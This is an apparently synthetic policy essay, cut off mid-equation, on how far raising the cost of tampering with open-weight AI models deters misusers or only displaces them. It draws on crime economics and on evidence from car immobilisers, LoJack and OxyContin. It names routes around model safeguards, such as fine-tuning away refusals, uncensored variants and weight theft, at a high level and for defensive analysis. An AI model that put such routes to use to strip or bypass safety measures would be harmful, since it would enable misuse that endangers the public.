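# When tampering with open AI models gets costlier: which attackers stop and which switch to another route

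## How an attacker chooses between tampering with an open model and another route

An open-weight AI model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers and customers use it through a service, so the provider can log what they ask, refuse a request or close an account. The difference matters most after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can patch or withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall an open one. When the paper was written, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month, and every copy will keep working whatever OpenAI decides.

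Developers of both open and hosted models try to stop their models from helping people build weapons, break into computers or make images of child abuse. With a hosted model, much of the protection comes from separate filters that screen questions and answers. Filters do little for an open model, since whoever runs it can switch them off. Here, "safeguard" means only a protection the developer has built into the model itself, such as a trained habit of refusing certain requests or a gap in its knowledge left by keeping dangerous texts out of the training data.

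Tampering means altering a downloaded model so that a safeguard no longer works. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of data. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defence can at best make tampering harder. A defence's tamper resistance is the amount of money, data, skill and time needed to undo it. They are pessimistic about current levels of resistance. Researchers who build defences often report that a model withstood thousands of hostile training examples, but outside testers have generally broken through within several hundred training steps, and even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars.

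Suppose better defences raise the cost of tampering with an open model from $10 to $10,000. Some attackers will pay, some will give up, and others will switch to something that serves them nearly as well, such as an older open model or a hosted one. Criminologists call this switch "displacement". The benefit of the higher cost depends largely on how many attackers switch and what they switch to.

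### The routes open to an attacker

An attacker, for this purpose, is anyone who wants help that a developer meant to withhold, from a teenager after a shocking picture to a state weapons laboratory. A route is one way of getting that help. Six are worth telling apart:

- Tampering with a recent open-weight model oneself.
- Downloading an uncensored variant, a copy from which somebody else has already removed the refusals. Casper and colleagues put the number of such text models in the thousands.
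- Running an older open model whose safeguards are weak or missing. It will do less than a new one, but copies stay in circulation.
- Getting a hosted model to help in spite of its rules. Hosted models are on average more capable than open ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but the provider may check identities, watch for misuse and cut a customer off.
- Paying or recruiting human experts.
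- Doing without AI, which covers both carrying on with textbooks, search engines and ordinary tools and dropping the plan.

Well-equipped attackers have a few more routes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists stealing a model's weights, training a copy on a hosted model's answers, buying access through middlemen and using a comparable model released abroad. Theft would be the most valuable, since a stolen model might come without any of the protections around the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025.

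The routes also demand different skills. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) divides technical ability into five levels. People at the lowest level can write prompts for an existing service, which is enough to try a hosted model. Those at the second can run a model on their own equipment, which gives them access to older models and uncensored variants. Only at the fourth level can people alter the weights directly. Tampering is therefore the hardest of the common routes to carry out oneself, but the easiest to benefit from secondhand, because one person at the fourth level can post a modified model for everyone at the second level to run.

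### Four tiers of attacker

People who assess AI misuse usually sort attackers by resources. Zhang uses technical skill, prior knowledge of the harmful subject, organisation, equipment, time and money, with money ranging from under $1,000 to over $10 million. He also summarises a five-level scheme from RAND, an American research institute, which runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) set budgets for the lower levels: up to $1,000 for a lone amateur, around $10,000 for one to three people, and up to $1 million for a syndicate comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months.

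Four tiers are enough to show who keeps tampering, who switches to another route and who stops. The boundaries are rough, and RAND's amateur attackers are criminals, unlike many casual users.

| Tier | Skill | Budget for one project | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | Can write prompts, perhaps run a downloaded model | Under $1,000, a few hours or days | Curiosity, mischief, petty gain |
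| Committed individuals or small groups | Some relevant training, few specialists | Around $10,000, weeks or longer | Grievance, ideology, sometimes money |
| Organised criminals | Experienced professionals with equipment already in place | Up to about $1 million, months | Profit |
| State programmes | Institutions that can alter models or build them | Millions of dollars and more, years | Military or political advantage |

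Attackers with more money do not always have more skill. Zhang gives the example of a small cell of home-grown extremists with little cash or equipment but plenty of subject knowledge and time. He deliberately leaves motive out of his scheme because he wants profiles that do not depend on who the attacker is. Predicting which route an attacker will choose does require motive, because motive and prior ability largely determine how much the help is worth to them. According to *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), AI can put cyberattacks within reach of people with basic technical knowledge, while state-backed groups, which already have the ability, gain speed and scale and perhaps some new methods.

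Developers are often vague about whom they are defending against. Zhang reviewed the published safety policies of twelve companies. The start-up Magic was unusually concrete about hacking, describing a gifted computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the terms, and the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such policies. A tampering cost of $10,000 is ten times the amateur's whole budget but one per cent of the syndicate's, so the figure means little unless developers specify which attacker it is supposed to stop.

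### Crime as a choice among options

The standard economic treatment starts from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968. In Becker's account, people commit an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in another activity, so criminals need not be a special sort of person. If the gain is *Y*, the chance of conviction *p* and the punishment (put into money) *f*, then the expected utility of the offence is *p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*), where *U* turns money into satisfaction. The number of offences a person commits depends on *p*, *f* and a catch-all term that includes the income available from legal work and other crimes. Becker says little about this other income, though a footnote cites evidence that offenders switch between offences. For AI misuse, the alternatives to tampering matter most, because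 a new hosted model or open release changes the number of people who tamper even if tampering stays just as hard.

Becker focuses mainly on deterring crime through arrest and punishment. Stigler (1974, originally 1970), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, adds that society can raise the cost of committing the crime, for example by making genuine banknotes more complicated so that counterfeits cost more to produce. Tamper resistance works in the same way. It raises the cost for everyone who attempts to tamper, without the developer having to catch or punish anyone, whereas a fine falls only on those who get caught. Katyal (1997), in *Deterrence's Difficulty*, makes a similar observation about illegal drugs. Buyers always pay the dealer but only sometimes go to jail, so a price rise can push them towards a different drug even where the threat of prison does not.

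Stigler is also a main source for the idea of marginal deterrence. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, he might as well take five thousand. Punishment has to rise with the seriousness of the crime, or people who will commit some crime anyway have no reason to choose a lesser one. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (Shavell 1992) formalizes this argument. When a person is deciding whether to commit one particular act, sanctions only have to deter that act. When the person is choosing among several harmful acts, sanctions also influence which act undeterred people commit, so the best sanctions may rise more steeply with harm. This result assumes that every act carries the same chance of capture because the police make one general effort. If they can direct effort at each act separately, the best sanctions are equal, presumably because the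 authorities can vary the chance of capture instead.

Doubling the cost of tampering with a model may well add a little deterrence, but it produces marginal deterrence in Stigler's sense only if the worse route becomes costlier relative to the milder ones. Hardening the most capable open model while weaker and older ones stay easy to misuse does this, because attackers who persist have a reason to settle for a weaker model. Hardening a weak model while a stronger one stays easy to misuse does the reverse, and could leave things worse than before. A legislature can at least look at all its penalties together. Katyal favours uniform sentencing guidelines for that reason, since piecemeal laws tend to ignore what offenders will switch to. No comparable body sets the cost of misusing each AI model; each developer makes that decision for its own models.

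Katyal's main contribution was to widen the comparison. Marginal deterrence, as he reads it, mostly concerns a crime and a bigger version of the same crime, while offenders often have quite different crimes to choose from. His rule can be put in one line. A person who would profit from crime A moves to crime B when

benefit of B − expected punishment for B > benefit of A − expected punishment for A

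and he refines it by subtracting from each side whatever other harm the person expects to suffer, such as addiction in the case of drugs. If no crime on the list has a benefit larger than its expected punishment, the person commits none. His running example is that harsh American penalties for crack cocaine may have pushed some users and dealers towards heroin. He offers it as an illustration, with "may" throughout, and says plainly that he lacks the data on offenders' preferences to show which crimes really replace which. The policy conclusion holds regardless of that example: from the benefit of reducing one crime, a legislator should subtract the harm of whatever replaces it.

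### A model of the attacker's choice

A simple model combines these ideas. Each route has a value, *V*, which is what the help is worth to the attacker beyond what they could do without AI, and a cost, *C*, which covers money, data, time and the expected punishment (the chance of getting caught times the penalty). The attacker rules out every route that costs more than their budget and takes the remaining one with the largest *V* − *C*. If *V* − *C* isn't positive for any remaining route, the attacker goes without AI.

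Now raise the cost of tampering and leave the rest alone. Someone who was tampering will do one of three things: go on and pay more, move to the next-best alternative, or stop. Write *gap* for the difference between *V* − *C* for tampering and *V* − *C* for the next-best alternative, counting "no AI" as an alternative worth zero. As long as the budget holds out,

loss to the attacker = the smaller of (rise in cost, gap)

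If the cost of tampering rises by less than the tampered model's original advantage over the attacker's next-best option, the attacker keeps tampering and pays the full increase. If it rises by more, the attacker switches, and further increases have no effect on them. For example, raising the cost from $10,000 to $1 million does not affect someone who switched at $5,000. The most an attacker can lose to tamper resistance is therefore that original advantage.

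A defence can stop protecting much even if nobody breaks it. If another developer releases an equally capable model with a weak safeguard, attackers can use that model instead, and the first model's resistance to tampering protects very little. Commey's paper treats the arrival of an adequate substitute as a random event with a certain rate per year, so the expected wait is one divided by the rate. If an attacker has several independent channels, their rates add up. For sophisticated adversaries the paper uses a rate of 0.95, which means a wait of about 1.05 years. If closing one channel cut the rate to 0.70, the wait would grow to 1.43 years, about four and a half months longer. Commey's rates are illustrative and the closed channel is invented here, but the arithmetic shows why closing one of many routes delays a well-connected attacker so little. An opportunist's other channels may add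 up to a rate near zero, in which case closing the one main route could work almost completely.

Commey also assumes that a safeguard discourages casual users but that sophisticated users remove it at no cost. Tamper resistance is meant to raise the cost for sophisticated users.

Whether the public is better off is a separate calculation from whether the attacker is worse off. Among the attackers who leave a route, the displaced share is the fraction who take up another route instead of stopping. Harm from this group falls only if

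displaced share × average harm by the new route < average harm by the old route

Suppose that 80 per cent of the attackers who stop tampering switch to an older model that enables half as much harm. The group then does 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of its previous harm, a fall of 60 per cent, so the policy can be worth having even when displacement is nearly complete. But if the new route does three times the damage, even modest displacement can make the policy harmful, because harm rises once more than a third of the group switches. This is consistent with the choice model. In that model, attackers who switch end up with less for themselves, since otherwise they would have switched already, but their private benefit is not the same as the damage to everyone else. Becker also uses separate functions for the harm of crime and the offender's gain.

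The condition is hard to apply when an attacker switches to a hosted model. The hosted model may be more capable, which would make each successful attack more harmful. The provider may also detect the misuse, refuse requests and close the account, which would reduce the number of successful attacks. "Harm by the new route" has to include both effects, and the second is hard to estimate from outside the company.

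### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Tampering with a new open model costs $10, and so does setting up and running an older, unguarded model. Four attackers, one from each tier, put different values on the two models. The developer then makes the new model far harder to tamper with, which raises the cost of tampering to $10,000.

| Attacker | Value of tampered new model | Value of older model | Gap | Choice when tampering costs $10,000 | Choice if the older model did not exist |
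|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | $100 | $60 | $40 | Older model | Quits |
| Small group (budget $5,000) | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 | Older model | No AI help |
| Criminals | $50,000 | $45,000 | $5,000 | Older model | Pays |
| State programme | $5,000,000 | $4,600,000 | $400,000 | Pays | Pays |

Before tampering gets costlier, everyone tampers with the new model because it is worth more than the older one and costs the same. Afterwards, the casual user would lose $9,900 by tampering with the new model but can still gain $50 with the older one, so they switch. The criminals switch too, because they would net $40,000 with the new model and $44,990 with the older one. The state programme would net $4,990,000 with the new model and $4,599,990 with the older one, so it keeps tampering with the new model. It would switch only if tampering cost more than $400,010.

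The small group switches routes for a different reason. Tampering would still be worth far more to it than the other route ($990,000 against $199,990), but it does not have the $10,000 that tampering now costs. A price rise of less than $10,000 therefore loses the group $800,000 in value. Tamper resistance affects the small group more than any other tier in this example, but the effect disappears if the group can borrow, save for a few months or find a sympathiser with money.

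This estimate crudely assumes that the public's loss equals each attacker's value. The three attackers who stopped tampering would have done $1,050,100 of damage and now do $245,060. Although the displaced share is 100 per cent, harm from these three falls by about 77 per cent, and nearly all of that reduction comes from the small group. When the state programme, which did not change its behaviour, is included, total harm falls by only 13 per cent. Different numbers would give a different split, but the example shows how much the result depends on whether the most dangerous attacker is the one who can pay.

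Removing the older model improves some of the results and worsens one. The casual user quits, because $100 of amusement isn't worth $10,000. The small group cannot afford AI help, though it may go ahead with its plan without any. The criminals return to the more capable model, because their best remaining option is to pay $10,000 for help worth $50,000. Marginal deterrence is meant to prevent this kind of move from a milder option to a stronger one. In practice, nobody can remove an older open model once people have copies. But the model can become less useful if the task comes to require abilities it never had, and then the last column of the table applies.

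The example assumes that each attacker tampers alone. If one skilled person does the $10,000 job and sells copies to a thousand buyers at $10 each, every buyer pays only what tampering originally cost. Katyal describes how penalties can leave a profitable market to the few sellers willing to take the risk, and high tampering costs might do the same for the few people able to do the work.

### Why a small part of the bill changes little

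The criminals in the example moved because they had a close substitute. Most real attacks also need many inputs besides AI. A fraud ring pays for servers, stolen data and people to move money, and a weapons project pays for materials, premises and staff. Economists have studied what happens in ordinary industries when one input becomes more expensive. They call demand for an input derived demand because it depends on demand for the final product, as a builder wants bricks only because customers want houses. Alfred Marshall and John Hicks worked out rules for how strongly a producer's demand for an input responds to its price. The response is weak when the input lacks good substitutes, when customers will buy the final product at almost any price, when the supply of the other inputs is fixed or nearly so, and, usually, when the input makes up a small part of the total cost.

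If the cost of tampering rises from $10 to $10,000, a group spending $1 million on an operation pays about one per cent more in total. If the operation was worth doing before, it almost certainly still is. A group spending $10,000 on an operation would pay about twice as much, and may well call it off.

The usual formula splits the response into two parts. Let *s* be the input's share of total cost, *σ* (the elasticity of substitution) the ease with which the producer can replace the input with others, and *η* the sensitivity of the final activity to its own total cost. With the other inputs available at fixed prices, and costs that rise in proportion to output, a one per cent increase in the input's price cuts the use of it by

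(1 − *s*) × *σ* + *s* × *η* per cent

The second term measures how many attackers abandon the attack. When tampering is one per cent of the cost, *s* is 0.01, so even with *η* at 2, a ten per cent rise in the price of tampering leads to only 0.2 per cent fewer attacks. The first term measures how many attackers switch routes, and a small cost share does not reduce it. With *σ* at 3, the same price rise would cut tampering by about 30 per cent, almost all of it through switching. For this reason, Hicks limited the small-share rule to cases where the final activity is more sensitive to cost than the input is easy to replace. For AI misuse, a small share means that few attackers will quit, but the number who switch depends on how good the alternatives are.

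The formula describes small price changes, so comparing the routes one by one is safer for a thousandfold jump. The shares also change as prices rise, so a cost that was trivial at $10 can determine a small group's choice at $10,000.

Attackers who pay for tampering have less money for everything else, a smaller consequence that Katyal calls the income effect. A syndicate that spends $10,000 on tampering may scale back some of its plans, but on a budget of $1 million this will be hard to notice.

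### How far attackers calculate

Becker's approach does not assume that attackers fill in tables like the one above. He says it does not need perfect knowledge or very fast calculation, and his claims are about how the number of offences responds on average. But the predictions about displacement depend on attackers knowing what else is available, and there are reasons to doubt that they do.

Katyal raises two problems with assuming that offenders weigh their options accurately. Many may not know the law, so a change in penalties cannot affect them directly. People's choices also depend on how options look as much as on what they are worth, and he cites work suggesting that people treat an 80 per cent chance much like a certainty. In AI, users might similarly not know the prices of their options or what substitutes exist. A casual user who finds that the latest model won't do what they want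 may not know that an older one would, and may lose interest. A model of attackers' choices that assumes they know their options would then overstate how many casual users switch to another route and understate how many give up. If these users can quickly get the answer on a forum, though, its predictions would be about right. Evidence is needed to tell which is more common.

Professional criminals probably come closest to the assumption. Stigler says that they follow the ordinary rules of occupational choice, weighing the returns and costs of one line of crime against other lines and against honest work, and counting imprisonment as a period of unemployment. They also make these choices repeatedly, so they have time to learn. A state programme may calculate just as carefully but under other constraints. For example, it may want to leave no trace with a foreign provider, which can make a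 hosted model very unattractive even when access is nearly free.

Katyal distinguishes people deterred by the threat of jail from people deterred by price. A hosted model costs little but exposes the user to detection, while tampering with an open model at home costs more and carries less risk of detection. If tampering becomes more expensive, an attacker who fears exposure, such as one with a reputation to lose, might therefore pay the higher price, while one who values the help equally but is short of cash might try a hosted service.

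The hardest attackers to predict are those who want one particular outcome. Katyal concedes that his reasoning fails when the benefits of two acts are too different to measure on the same scale. Someone set on a specific form of mass violence may see the lesser harm an older model can help with as no substitute. In the model of attacker choice, the next-best alternative is then worth close to nothing, so the attacker will spend up to the limit of their budget on tampering and try to raise more. That person's money and skill matter far more than the comparison between routes, and an outsider can at least try to estimate both.

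## Immobilisers, tracking devices and car theft

When one route gets harder, some attackers will switch to another, but the choice model doesn't show how many. Economists have measured this switching for car theft, where registries and insurers record which cars thieves take and manufacturers introduced two effective protections at known dates. An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting without its own key. LoJack is a small radio transmitter, hidden in the car, that lets trackers find it after a theft. Immobilisers in the Netherlands and LoJack in Mexico protected some cars but shifted part of the theft to others. In American cities, LoJack seems to have protected even cars that didn't have it.

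### The European immobiliser rule

In November 1995 the European Union adopted a rule that required an immobiliser in every new passenger car from October 1998. The device prevents hot-wiring, which thieves had commonly used to start cars. Manufacturers began fitting immobilisers before the deadline, and the share of new Dutch cars with one rose from about 20 per cent in 1994 to 100 per cent in 1998. In the first years the device was almost impossible to defeat. Thieves could still steal the key or haul the car away on a truck, but both took more time and were riskier than hot-wiring.

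Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, studied 24 common models using Dutch records of every car theft from 1995 to 2008. They compared cars of the same model built before and after the immobiliser became standard, allowing for the car's age, its year of manufacture and the calendar year. Because the device became standard in different models at different times between 1995 and 1998, they could separate its effect from a general improvement in car security. Comparing cars with and without an owner-bought alarm would have been misleading, since the cars with alarms may face more theft to begin with.

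Thieves stole protected cars about 51 per cent less often than unprotected ones of the same model and age (a gap of 0.72 in the logarithm of the theft rate). The paper reports 72 per cent because it treats differences in logarithms as percentages, which overstates large falls. Part of the gap arose because thieves had turned to the older, unprotected cars. Compared with the period before protected versions went on sale, theft of protected cars fell by about 37 per cent (0.46 in logarithms), while theft of unprotected ones rose by about 30 per cent (0.26). The estimate of the rise is imprecise, and the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly 70 per cent.

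The authors subtract the rise from the gap and conclude that the device cut car theft overall by 46 per cent, which the abstract rounds to 50. The version they later published in the *Economic Journal*, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives 40 per cent, which is the better figure to quote. Citing the published article in *The great American car crime decline* (2025), the criminologist Graham Farrell gives a reduction of 60 per cent before displacement and 40 per cent after it, so displacement offset about a third of the effect.

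Subtracting one percentage from another ignores how many cars are in each group. Suppose that all cars start with the same theft rate, that protected cars then lose 37 per cent of their thefts and that unprotected cars gain 30 per cent. If half of all cars have the device, total theft falls by only about 4 per cent. If nine in ten have it, total theft falls by about 30 per cent. If few cars have it, the same calculation gives a rise in total theft, which is hard to believe because a few protected cars can't displace that many thieves. The 30 per cent is an average over 14 years, and displacement probably varied a good deal during that time. Still, the pattern of larger falls in theft when more cars are protected fits other countries. Russell Webster, who writes about drugs and crime, summarises a cross-country report by Nick Morgan and colleagues which found that immobilisers had little effect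 at first, because thieves switched to older cars, and a pronounced effect once most cars had them.

Farrell argues that displacement matters less in the long run than the Dutch estimate suggests, because thieves have fewer easy cars to turn to each year. Nearly 90 per cent of Dutch cars had an immobiliser twenty years after the device first appeared. Australia spread immobilisers faster through a national programme to fit them to cars already on the road, and Farrell says this is why theft of older cars fell there at the same time as theft of new ones.

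The device deterred some thieves more than others. Van Ours and Vollaard found that it cut theft of the cheapest two classes of car by about half, of mid-range cars by a little under 30 per cent, and of executive cars by perhaps 15 per cent, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Police investigators also said that people looking for a joyride or a lift home after a night out gave up more readily than professionals stealing cars to sell. On their own, these findings could also mean that joyriders had moved to older cars. But Farrell reports that in England and Wales theft for joyriding and transport largely disappeared while theft for resale and parts did not, so many casual thieves must have stopped stealing cars altogether.

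The protection lasted about ten years before thieves found a way to start a car without the original key, a method that took preparation and technical knowledge. Keyless entry later led to a rise in thefts in which the thief relays the key's signal to the car, according to Auto Express' *What is an immobiliser and does my car have one?* Dutch car theft rose again in 2025, according to Dutch News' *Car theft up again in 2025, Toyota and Kia Sportage most wanted* (2026), though a rise in a single year can have many causes. Even with only a decade of protection, immobilisers were cheap. The published article puts the cost at 1,700 euros per theft averted (34 cars fitted at 50 euros each), and the working paper cites a British estimate that a vehicle theft costs society about 6,600 euros.

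### When one carmaker protects its cars first

The United States never required immobilisers in all new cars, and after twenty years only about a third of American cars had one. General Motors, whose cars accounted for more than half of new-vehicle thefts in 1985, began fitting them to its most stolen models in 1986. Farrell compared those models with similar American cars that did not get immobilisers. Between 1983–88 and 1992–95, thefts per 1,000 cars fell from 9.5 to 2.1 for the models with immobilisers and from 4.5 to 4.3 for the others.

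Theft in the comparison group stayed flat, which is evidence against heavy displacement, since a thief who could no longer take a Chevrolet Camaro might have been expected to take a Ford Mustang. But as General Motors and then Ford protected their high-risk cars, theft of Chryslers and Hondas went up. Chrysler's theft rate peaked in 1994, when five of the ten most stolen new models were Chryslers. Farrell thinks thieves were probably moving to the next-best easy targets, and that this faded as the remaining manufacturers adopted the device. He infers this from the timing of the trends and doesn't estimate how many thefts moved.

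### Trackers in Fords that thieves could recognise

*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) did quantify this. In 2001, Ford's Mexican company began installing LoJack free in certain new models sold in certain states, starting with the Windstar in Jalisco. By 2003 the programme covered nine models and four states, an area that includes Mexico City and Guadalajara. The transmitter is the size of a deck of cards, is hidden in a random place in the car and transmits only after the owner reports a theft. Nothing on the outside of the car shows that it is there, but Ford's dealers advertised which models had it, so thieves could tell which cars to avoid.

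The study used insurers' records of thefts from 1999 to 2004 and sales figures for each model and state. Gonzalez-Navarro compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for trends in each state, and estimated the effect separately for four groups. A standard evaluation would instead compare states with and without the programme. If thieves moved to states without it, theft would rise there and make the programme look better than it was.

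| Cars | Thefts a year before | Change | Change in thefts a year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoJack models in LoJack states | 247 | −48% | −119 (2) |
| Other models in LoJack states | 3,873 | −8% | −298 (236) |
| LoJack models in other states, without the device | 42 | +52% | +22 (5) |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +5% | +42 (49) |

The programme prevented 119 thefts a year of protected cars, but thieves took 22 more a year of the same models in states where Ford sold them without the device, which is 18 per cent of the number prevented. Theft of these models more than doubled in states within 320 kilometres of a LoJack state and did not change measurably further away. Gonzalez-Navarro explains this pattern by thieves supplying the market for spare parts. A workshop that needs parts for a Windstar can take them from one stolen in the next state, but not from a stolen Nissan.

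The net-harm condition from the choice model can be applied here by counting thefts instead of attackers. With a displaced share of 18 per cent, harm falls unless a displaced theft does more than about 5.4 times as much damage as a prevented one, which seems very unlikely for two thefts of the same model of car. If the damage is equal, 82 per cent of the benefit remains.

The 18 per cent includes only the displacement that the study could measure well. The other two groups contain many more cars, and their estimates are much rougher. Thefts of other models in other states rose by 42, with a standard error of 49, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 50 to a rise of 140, which would be more than the programme prevented. If the true rise was 42, the displaced share would be 54 per cent, and the policy would do net harm if a displaced theft were about twice as damaging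 as a prevented one. The estimate for other models in LoJack states is a large fall, and is just as uncertain. Gonzalez-Navarro finds no clear evidence of movement between models, but the estimates are too rough to rule it out.

An earlier draft, Gonzalez-Navarro's *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), found that theft of protected cars fell by 55 per cent and concluded that thefts in neighbouring states had replaced most of the thefts averted. The published version put that share at 18 per cent, and the size of the change is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact figure.

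Ford ended the programme in 2006. It had hoped that the device would sell more cars, and market share did not rise.

### Trackers that thieves could not see

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied parts of the United States where 1.5 to 2 per cent of cars carried LoJack, a tracking device sold to any car owner who wanted one. Thieves could not tell which cars had it, so buying one did not make the buyer's own car less likely to be stolen, and any fall in theft benefited all car owners in the area. Ayres and Levitt found that car theft fell sharply in central cities and less in the rest of the state, with no appreciable change in other crimes. They estimated that every three devices installed in central cities prevented one theft a year. NBER's summary of the study, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), reports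 that after the device arrived, car theft fell by 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles, though LoJack may not have caused all of these falls.

Gonzalez-Navarro's 2008 draft contains a small model of why the same device had opposite effects on other people's cars. A thief steals a car if

*B* × (1 − *P*) − *J* × *P* ≥ *C*

where *B* is what a workshop pays for the car, *P* is the chance that the police or the tracker recover it first, *J* is the loss from going to jail and *C* is the cost of finding and taking the car. In Mexico thieves knew that *P* was high for some Fords and low for everything else, so they had a reason to look elsewhere. In American cities they had to use the same average *P* for every car of a similar kind.

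With 2 per cent of cars fitted, that average hardly rises, so falls as large as Boston's look puzzling. The risk to the workshop builds up faster, because every stolen car it takes in might carry a transmitter that leads the police there. If each car has a 2 per cent chance of doing so, a workshop that takes in 50 has a 64 per cent chance of discovery (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). LoJack helped the police in Los Angeles break up 53 such workshops.

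Something similar happened by accident in Mexico. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the tracking service, and only 60 per cent did. Thieves could not tell who had stopped paying. Theft of protected models was 51 per cent lower in the first year and still 44 per cent lower in the second.

People have little reason to buy protection that mostly benefits others. Ayres and Levitt estimated that an extra device in a high-crime area brought society up to 15 times what it cost, but that buyers received less than a tenth of the benefit. As a result, too few people bought one. An open-model developer who makes tampering harder is in a similar position if most of the benefit goes to the public. Ford's decision to cancel is a fair guide to what a company does when a protection fails to bring in customers. Europe ensured that every new car had an immobiliser by making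 them compulsory.

### Old cars and old models

The car studies differ in whether protection was universal or partial, and in whether thieves could see it. The EU rule covered every manufacturer, whereas a developer who makes an open model harder to tamper with protects only that model. The closer parallels are General Motors in the late 1980s, when thieves could turn to Chryslers instead, and Ford in Mexico, where the same car was sold without the device a few hours' drive away.

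Even a rule that bound every AI developer would cover only new releases. The EU immobiliser rule also covered only new cars, but it worked because owners scrap old ones. Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that replacing nearly the whole fleet takes about 25 years, and displacement shrinks as older cars are replaced. Old open models remain available, and nobody can add a safeguard to every existing copy in the way that Australia fitted immobilisers to its older cars.

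Car theft also uses up the easy targets. In the 2008 model, *C* rises with the number of cars stolen because thieves take the most convenient ones first, so each displaced thief makes theft a little harder for the next. Downloading an AI model leaves it available to everyone else, so a hundred thousand people can switch to the same older model without making it harder for any of them. Distance seems to have limited displacement in Mexico, but it hardly matters for a download.

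The Mexican thieves were also unusually selective, since parts from one car model rarely fit another. Someone who wants help writing malicious code doesn't care which company trained the AI model, as long as it is good enough. For these reasons, 18 per cent is probably too low a guess for open models wherever an older model can do the job.

The comparison is more favourable to defenders when attackers need abilities that only the newest models have. A fifteen-year-old hatchback is as good for a joyride as a new one, but professional thieves who wanted young cars to sell ran out of easy ones within a few years of the immobiliser rule. Attackers who need the newest abilities are in the same position as the professionals, because older models are useless to them.

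The immobiliser's durability is the part of the Dutch result that carries over least to open models. Thieves took about ten years to find a practical way round it, and even then they had to repeat the work for every car. The safeguards of open models usually fail far sooner, and anyone can then use the same altered copy.

### Whether attackers can see the protection

Anyone who downloads a model knows its name, can read what others have written about it, and can test it in private as often as they like. If it refuses, they can try another without anyone noticing. Today's safeguards in open models are therefore about as visible to attackers as LoJack was to thieves in the Ford Windstar, and attackers are likely to switch to other models. Some researchers have tried to build defences that become visible only after tampering, by making the altered model give wrong answers.

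A hidden defence would protect other developers' models only if attackers could not tell which models had it. If everyone knew that one company's models gave unreliable answers after tampering, attackers would switch to other companies' models. American car thieves could not avoid protected cars in this way, because any car might have carried a transmitter.

The LoJack transmitter also worked by leading police to the stolen car. A downloaded model has nothing comparable because it can run offline. Hosted models are much closer to LoJack, since customers don't know whose conversations the provider is reading. An attacker who gives up on tampering and tries a hosted model is therefore moving to a place with hidden monitoring, whereas car thieves in Mexico moved to states where LoJack had no receivers.

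## The OxyContin pill that was made harder to crush

When the maker of the painkiller OxyContin redesigned the pill in 2010 to make it harder to crush, many Americans who misused it had a deadlier drug to turn to. By contrast, a car thief who gives up on a protected car and steals another does about as much harm as before. The redesign is the closest physical parallel to a tamper-resistant AI model, because the company built the protection into the product and left normal use unaffected.

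### What changed in August 2010

Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin in 1996. Its active ingredient, oxycodone, is an opioid, like morphine and heroin. Each pill released the drug over 12 hours, so it held a large amount, 10 to 80 milligrams. Percocet, an older oxycodone pill, held 2.5 to 10. Crushing an OxyContin pill released the whole dose at once, which gave a stronger high and a greater risk of addiction and death.

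In April 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a version of OxyContin that was hard to break, crush or dissolve. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) reports that Purdue stopped shipping the old pill on 5 August and shipped only the new one from 9 August, without public notice. Under pressure, the new pill turned to gum instead of powder. Its price stayed the same, and patients who swallowed it whole got the same pain relief. Researchers call such drugs "abuse-deterrent" or, according to *Monitoring of Internet Forums to Evaluate Reactions*, "tamper-resistant" formulations.

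The protection was incomplete, as safeguards in open models are. People could still swallow too many pills, and some found time-consuming ways to defeat the new design. Purdue had one advantage over an AI developer in that the old pills ran out. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) cite figures showing that the old version fell from 7.4 per cent of OxyContin prescriptions in January 2011 to 0.6 per cent that December.

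The redesign reduced misuse of OxyContin itself. The share of Americans who reported misusing it in a national survey fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014. Over the same years, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after hardly changing for a decade. Heroin acts on the body much as oxycodone does, and it had become far cheaper. Evans et al. estimate that a pure gram cost more than $3,000 in 1981 and less than $500 in 2012. By then dealers were also delivering heroin to suburbs and small towns.

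### Tracing heroin deaths to the new pill

The new pill replaced the old one everywhere at the same time, so there was no untouched state to compare with the rest. Alpert and her co-authors used a difference in exposure instead. Before the change, the share of people misusing OxyContin ranged from 0.26 per cent in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island, and the new pill should have had more effect where more people had been crushing the old one. Their basic equation is

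heroin death rate in a state in year *t* = the state's usual level + the national level in year *t* + *δ*ₜ × the state's earlier misuse rate + error

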